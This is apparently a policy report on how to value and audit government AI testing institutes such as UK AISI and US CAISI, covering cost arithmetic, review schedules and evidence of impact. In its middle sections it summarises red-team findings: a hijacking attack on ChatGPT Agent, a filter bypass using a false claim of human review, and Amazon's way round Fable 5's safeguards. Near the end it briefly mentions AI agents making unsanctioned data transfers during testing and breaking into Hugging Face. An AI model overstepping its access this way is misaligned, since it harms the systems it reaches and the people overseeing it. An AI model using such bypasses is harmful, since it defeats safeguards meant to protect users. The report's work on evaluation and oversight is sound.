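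The calculation also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A £10 million loss spread across a bank's shareholders counts the same as £10,000 taken from each of 1,000 pensioners. The cost of a safeguard may fall on a developer while the benefit goes to people in another country. Weights can correct for this, for example by counting the pensioners' losses three times, but economists can't choose the weights for a government. Extinction raises the same difficulty in an extreme form. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people count all the human lives that would never exist, which makes the loss so large that it far outweighs everything else in the sum.

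They also object that money is a poor measure of lost freedom. When a government restricts what people may build because of a disputed belief, it loses legitimacy, and nobody knows what price to put on that loss. An institute can reduce these problems by reporting the harm to each group separately and leaving the final comparison to ministers, who, unlike testers, can be voted out.

Finally, a result has no value in this calculation if nobody will act on it. Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove this in *Reliability of AI Agents* for a company that evaluates its own AI agent. If the company can't make repairs, or has set its repair schedule in advance, the evaluation is worth nothing however accurate it is. They conclude that nobody can judge an evaluation budget separately from the repair budget.

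A test is worth less if its results might be ignored. This is a particular risk for testing institutes because most of them can't order a company to do anything. If there is only a 30% chance that ministers or the developer would respond to an alarm, the good test's value falls from £5.86 million to about £1.76 million. A government could then gain more by deciding in advance how it would respond than by paying for a more accurate test.

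*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to identify the decision that depends on a test before they build it. An institute could require each proposal to name who will use the result and what they would do after a high score and after a low one. If they would do the same thing either way, the institute should usually drop the test. Users can include organizations as well as ministers. For example, a hospital may fix its own systems after reading a published report on a new kind of attack, which is another reason to publish.

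### Reserved money and review dates

This calculation will rule out some questions only because nobody has worked on them. In 2023 an institute couldn't have stated the false-alarm rate of a test for whether an agent would attack strangers, because no such test existed. If an institute funds only tests with a known value, it will never develop new ones.

An institute can protect exploratory research by reserving a fixed share of its budget for it, perhaps a tenth. At AISI's planned £60 million a year, that would be £6 million, enough for 30 grants of £200,000. Setting the share takes judgement. It needs to be large enough to keep urgent tests of new models from absorbing the staff who were supposed to explore, but if it is too large, ministers may ask why the institute is doing research that universities could do.

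Exploratory projects still need a stated purpose. Under the method in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, a trial that costs more than its information is worth can go ahead only if its supporters give an independent reason. For an exploratory grant, the reason might be that a year's work could produce a first usable measure. Research on the moral status of AI systems could qualify for a small grant, because better measures would help even people who doubt that any current system can suffer. After the year, the institute could stop the project if the researchers don't have a measure that other teams can reproduce.

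*Radical Optionality* argues for keeping choices open instead of estimating probabilities. It assumes a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, with deep uncertainty about how. For an institute, this approach favours spending that is useful in many futures, such as secure computers, general testing tools and staff who can move between subjects. A specialised biology laboratory would keep fewer choices open. The drawback is that an institute can use flexibility as an excuse for never finishing anything.

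Resilience is the other alternative when a test is weak. Suppose better emergency planning costs £3 million and would halve the damage from the example accident, from £1,000 million to £500 million. With no useful test, the planning cuts the expected loss from £10 million to £5 million, a net gain of £2 million. With the good test, it cuts the loss from £4.14 million to £3.14 million, and this £1 million saving is less than the planning costs. Poor tests therefore strengthen the case for general preparation. These figures understate the value of planning, because it would also help against accidents caused by models the institute never examines.

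Every priority also needs a date for the institute to reconsider it, because the evidence behind it becomes outdated. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one assessment a year was too slow, and they began publishing updates between annual reports.

Zhang and Esposito show how to choose the interval between evaluations. They studied a company's AI interviewer using human ratings of 2,611 real job interviews from March to August 2026. The interviewer's reliability changed noticeably even when the company's records showed no change to the software. After about five weeks, the likely error in an old evaluation was as large as the biggest change the company had made on purpose. The five-week figure is a rough estimate based on a few sudden shifts in one product, so it would be a mistake to apply it directly to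 frontier models.

The reasoning carries over better than the number. When changes between evaluations matter more than sampling error, the best interval is:

Interval = √(2 × cost of one evaluation ÷ (cost of being wrong × speed of change))

The institute should test twice as often if models start to change four times as fast, and half as often if a test becomes four times as expensive. It should also keep scores comparable between reviews, because if it changes graders, it could mistake a difference in grading for a change in the model's safety. In the study, one reviewer was so much stricter than another that the agent's improvement almost disappeared from the raw scores when the stricter one joined.

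An institute might reasonably review hacking every three months, biological misuse every six and slower-moving questions once a year. It should review sooner after events such as a model getting nearly full marks on a test, a serious incident or a new safeguard that changes what acting would require. At each review, it should have to say which work it will stop, since otherwise old tests will gradually use up the money reserved for new questions.

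## Judging whether an institute is worth its budget

A legislator or auditor who wants to know whether a testing institute deserves its money can ask four questions in order:

1. What did it test, and how thoroughly?
2. What did it find that the developer didn't already know?
3. What did the developer or the government change as a result?
4. What would have happened without the institute?

Institutes usually answer the first question publicly, because a count of models is easy to publish and reveals little. Evidence on the other three questions is scarcer, and much of it comes from the companies whose models the institutes test.

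### What the institutes have tested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't seem to have updated its count of systems tested, more than 30 over two years, since late 2025. About five of the 41 posts on its blog from February to October 2026 mainly assess particular models, such as GPT-5.5. NIST's total of more than 40 for CAISI counts evaluations instead of systems, so an auditor should ask for the list behind each institute's number, including the risks covered and the staff days spent on each model.

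The two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 is an example of an entry on such a list. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' warning before the planned download date.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that involve attacking the software inside the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. It reached step 17 of 32 on average on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in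 one of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 40% for its success rate.

Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench and made it public, so a private laboratory could have produced the first result. AISI built The Last Ones, and few others could have run that part of the assessment. The assessment was useful to anyone defending a network, but it reports no changes by Moonshot in response.

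CAISI's reports on Chinese models raise a similar question. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but NIST called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI combined the results of nine widely used public benchmarks, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Officials may trust a government comparison more than a company's, but other testers can run public benchmarks too. The letter from Senator Budd's office does not name any business that the DeepSeek reports steered away from an unsafe model, but a short survey of corporate buyers could show whether there were any.

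### Flaws that developers fixed

The best evidence that government testers find things developers have missed is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws. It then combined them with a hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions divert the agent from its task, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they were logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

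AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, from May to August 2025, on safeguards against biological misuse. It attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports and responded by changing its products, correcting how it enforced its rules and retraining some of the filters that detect dangerous requests. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger, because a successful attack now took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings while the attacker was developing it.

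Government testers found equally basic problems at Anthropic. They could get past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic patched that flaw, but another attack disguised harmful conversations so well that the company redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

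OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts on the same day, 12 September 2025. NIST then cited them as evidence of CAISI's results, and AISI welcomed them in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. An auditor who found the same account in all four places would therefore still be relying mainly on two sources, both of them companies being tested.

The companies' accounts have some credibility, since it is embarrassing to admit that a false claim of human review was enough to bypass a filter. But the companies benefit if voluntary testing looks successful, because that weakens the case for compulsory testing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. An auditor with access to the original reports could check their dates against the developer's repair records, which would be much better evidence than a blog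 post.

### Releases that waited for government tests

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The wider release followed on 9 July, two weeks after the request was reported.

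The evidence linking the tests to the release comes from an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A White House official denied that the government had approved anything and said that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". Nobody has said publicly that CAISI found a flaw. If it found none, the two weeks provided some reassurance but delayed the release, and an auditor shouldn't count the delay itself as a success.

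The other case began with a private tester. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Amazon researchers found a way round its safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 from everyone.

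Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts more harmless programming work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. It doesn't say whether CAISI tested the old safeguards before the launch. If it did, CAISI either missed Amazon's method or didn't think it was serious.

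The method may not have been very serious, since Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. But administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon's discovery had confirmed their concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited an evaluation by the department's export-control bureau (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). CAISI's part in the decision is therefore hard to separate from the bureau's.

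| Case | What changed | Who attests to it | Likely result without the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI fixed two flaws | OpenAI | The flaws would probably have lasted longer |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards | Product fixes and retrained filters | OpenAI, which also reports AISI's view | Other testers might have found some of the flaws |
| Anthropic's filters | Patches and a redesign | Anthropic | Other testers might have found the simpler flaws |
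| GPT-5.6 | Wide release followed extra tests | An unnamed source; the White House denies giving approval | Perhaps an earlier wide release |
| Claude Fable 5 | A new filter and the model's return | Anthropic, for CAISI's role | Amazon had already found the flaw |

### What would have happened anyway

The last column is mostly judgement, because nobody can know what would have happened in 2025 without the institutes. OpenAI had other outside testers, and its biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns. Some of AISI's dozen or so reports probably described flaws that someone else would have found within weeks. Others would have been more likely to miss the ChatGPT Agent attack, because it needed expertise in both ordinary hacking and AI.

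An auditor can estimate how much sooner the institute found a flaw than the developer would have, and credit the institute with the damage avoided in that time. If the developer would have found the flaw three months later, and criminals would have caused £200,000 of damage a month until then, the finding would be worth £600,000, even if the total possible damage was much larger. The monthly figure would usually be a guess, but the developer's testing plan would help show how soon the developer might have looked in the right place.

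Improvements in safeguards are harder to attribute. By late 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method against one leading system, but needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack for another released six months later. This 40-fold increase in effort is based on only two systems and one subject, biological misuse. The companies had also added new layers of protection, so AISI can't take credit for the whole improvement.

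AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. It thinks resistance depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into safeguards. If so, an outside tester who persuades a developer to do more of that work can make its models harder to attack. An auditor could look for this effect by comparing developers that cooperate with AISI with those that don't, but careful developers are probably more likely to cooperate in the first place.

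AISI's free software raises the same problem. Beaumont reports that governments, companies and academics use Inspect, its toolkit for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's tools. Without Inspect, some users would have bought or written something else. If 100 organisations each saved £25,000 of engineering time a year, the benefit would be £2.5 million, about 4% of AISI's 2025–26 budget. Shared software also makes results easier to compare, a benefit an auditor would have to value separately.

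### Cost per model tested

Dividing an institute's spending by the number of models it has evaluated gives a crude cost per model. At its 2025–26 budget of £66 million a year, AISI would have spent £132 million in two years, or £4.4 million (about $5.9 million) for each of 30 systems. At $10 million a year from March 2024, CAISI would have received about $22 million by May 2026, or roughly $540,000 for each of its 40 evaluations. On these figures, AISI's cost per system is 11 times CAISI's cost per evaluation.

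The comparison is unreliable because two reasonable adjustments would shrink the gap from 11 times to less than three. If half of AISI's money went on research, grants and advice, and CAISI counted two evaluations for each model, AISI would have spent about $3 million per model and CAISI about $1.1 million. Neither institute publishes the figures needed to replace these assumptions.

A count of the models AISI has tested leaves out the time it spends on advice. It briefs national security officials and runs exercises to prepare them for a crisis. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress on AI agents. In its early years, AISI also had to build its first tests, a one-off task that it said had taken thousands of hours by November 2024.

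A target based on cost per model would also reward shallow tests. AISI could halve its cost per model by running short tests with low computing limits on twice as many systems. AISI itself has warned that low-budget evaluations can distort decisions about risk and model release, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Cost per flaw is also a poor measure. Beaumont lists 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise with the security company Gray Swan that tested how easily attackers could misdirect AI agents. Dividing AISI's annual budget by that number gives about £1,000 per vulnerability. This low figure means almost nothing, because one report that leads a developer to redesign its safeguards may be worth more than thousands of small variations on a known trick.

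### Criticisms and replies

MPs have worried about AISI's dependence on company goodwill almost since the institute began. In May 2024 the Commons science committee praised its team but expressed "major concern" that AISI couldn't get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar criticism in July 2026, though it described AISI's technical capacity as world-class. It called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

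Supporters of voluntary testing defend it on legal grounds and by its results. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that the US administration has no authority to make companies submit frontier models for vetting, but can already arrange voluntary tests through CAISI and CISA. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased safeguards and the private reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. A law that forced companies to hand over their models couldn't easily make engineers this helpful. Governments can still use both approaches, compelling only the companies that refuse voluntary testing.

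A more damaging criticism is that no one is required to act when an institute finds a danger. In January 2026 the government was asked in Parliament what it could do to stop the release of a model that AISI thought might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. Narayan answered that the government believes in regulating AI at the point of use, and pointed to powers in sector-specific laws. Those laws are poorly suited to a model that isn't yet in use.

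*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs from three parties on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in Britain's approach, including no legal right to access AI models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no power to stop dangerous systems. Most of the gaps are in the government's powers, so a larger budget for AISI wouldn't close them.

The government defends AISI as a source of evidence. In April 2026 Narayan described its role as building an evidence base for government decisions, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that its findings will inform policy. A legislator can test this defence by asking ministers to name three decisions that AISI's findings changed. The safeguard repairs show that developers respond, but a repair costs them much less than cancelling a launch. There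 seems to be no public case of a developer abandoning a release because AISI or CAISI advised it to.

An ordinary test of a finished model can miss some risks. To examine these, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators work inside a company, with the same access as the staff who assess similar risks. They would review how the company monitors and restricts its own agents, and could take serious concerns to the government if the company failed to act. The government would still need the power to act on those concerns.

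Critics can also cite Amazon's discovery and the public benchmarks as signs that government testers repeat private work. Anthropic thinks the two kinds of tester complement each other. Its public rewards for reporting flaws bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams that work with a system for months find more complicated attacks. CAISI can also use classified facilities and experts from defence and energy agencies. The criticism about repeated work is therefore strongest for ordinary benchmarks on public models. An institute could often leave those to others after checking a sample of their results.

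Finally, a government test can reassure people more than it should. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, an academic assessment from April 2026, rates AISI's accountability as "adequate" and finds it more transparent than any voluntary scheme. But it warns that AISI's arrangements assume cooperation, and that tests can show a dangerous ability exists but can't prove it is absent. AISI accepts much of this, stating in its trends report that it may underestimate what models can do and that readers shouldn't treat the results as a forecast.

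Companies have less reason to repeat such warnings. Anthropic reported CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards, but CAISI had published no report on those safeguards that readers could check. An institute could reduce the risk of selective quotation by requiring any company that quotes its opinion to publish the test's conditions and limits too.

### Who has audited the institutes

Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) published its audit of the science department's 2025–26 accounts in July 2026, according to the NAO's *Science and innovation*. A financial audit checks whether a department recorded its spending properly and had Parliament's authority for it. The NAO uses value-for-money studies to judge whether the money achieved much. It published one on transport innovation in May but doesn't seem to have done one on AISI.

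Parliamentary committees have asked more of the right questions, though with some difficulty. In September 2026, Byrne complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and had then offered a date when MPs were away. MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with AISI before AISI gave evidence on 13 October (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Hearing from the companies first was sensible because MPs could compare their account with AISI's. In September, the chair of the House of Commons science committee also asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

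### Figures to publish each year

An institute could answer most of an auditor's questions with eight figures:

- Models tested before and after release, with the median number of staff days spent on each
- Spending on tests, research, grants and advice, shown separately
- Serious flaws reported, and how many the developer says it already knew about
- The median time developers took to fix a serious flaw, and the number still open after 90 days
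- Releases, safeguards or government decisions that changed, with confirmation from whoever made the decision
- Serious flaws that others found in models the institute had already tested
- Incidents that the institute's own tests caused
- Outside organisations that regularly use its tools

The sixth figure would be uncomfortable, but it is the best check on how good the tests are. Amazon's discovery would count against CAISI if CAISI had tested Fable 5 before launch. The seventh figure is included because testing can do harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its July 2026 incident after noticing "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI published its own account of what the agents had done, and an auditor should credit it for that as well as record the failure.

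An institute can publish most of these figures even when its findings are secret. CAISI could say, for example, that it reported 12 serious flaws and that developers fixed 10 within 30 days, without naming a company or describing an attack. It could do this even while its reports on American and foreign models are paused.

Someone with a security clearance has to check the rest. A committee of cleared legislators or the Commerce Department's inspector general could read a random sample of ten evaluations, interview the developers separately and publish only a judgement on each of the four questions. Random selection matters because an institute that chose its own examples would choose its successes.

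An institute can also prove later that it gave an early warning. When it finishes a secret report, it can publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. Once the danger has passed, it can release the report, and anyone can check that the text still produces the same code, which it wouldn't if a word had been changed. This wouldn't show that the warning was correct or that anyone acted on it, and an institute could still hide its mistakes by never releasing the reports that contain them. It should therefore commit in advance to a release date for each report, or let an auditor decide which ones stay secret.
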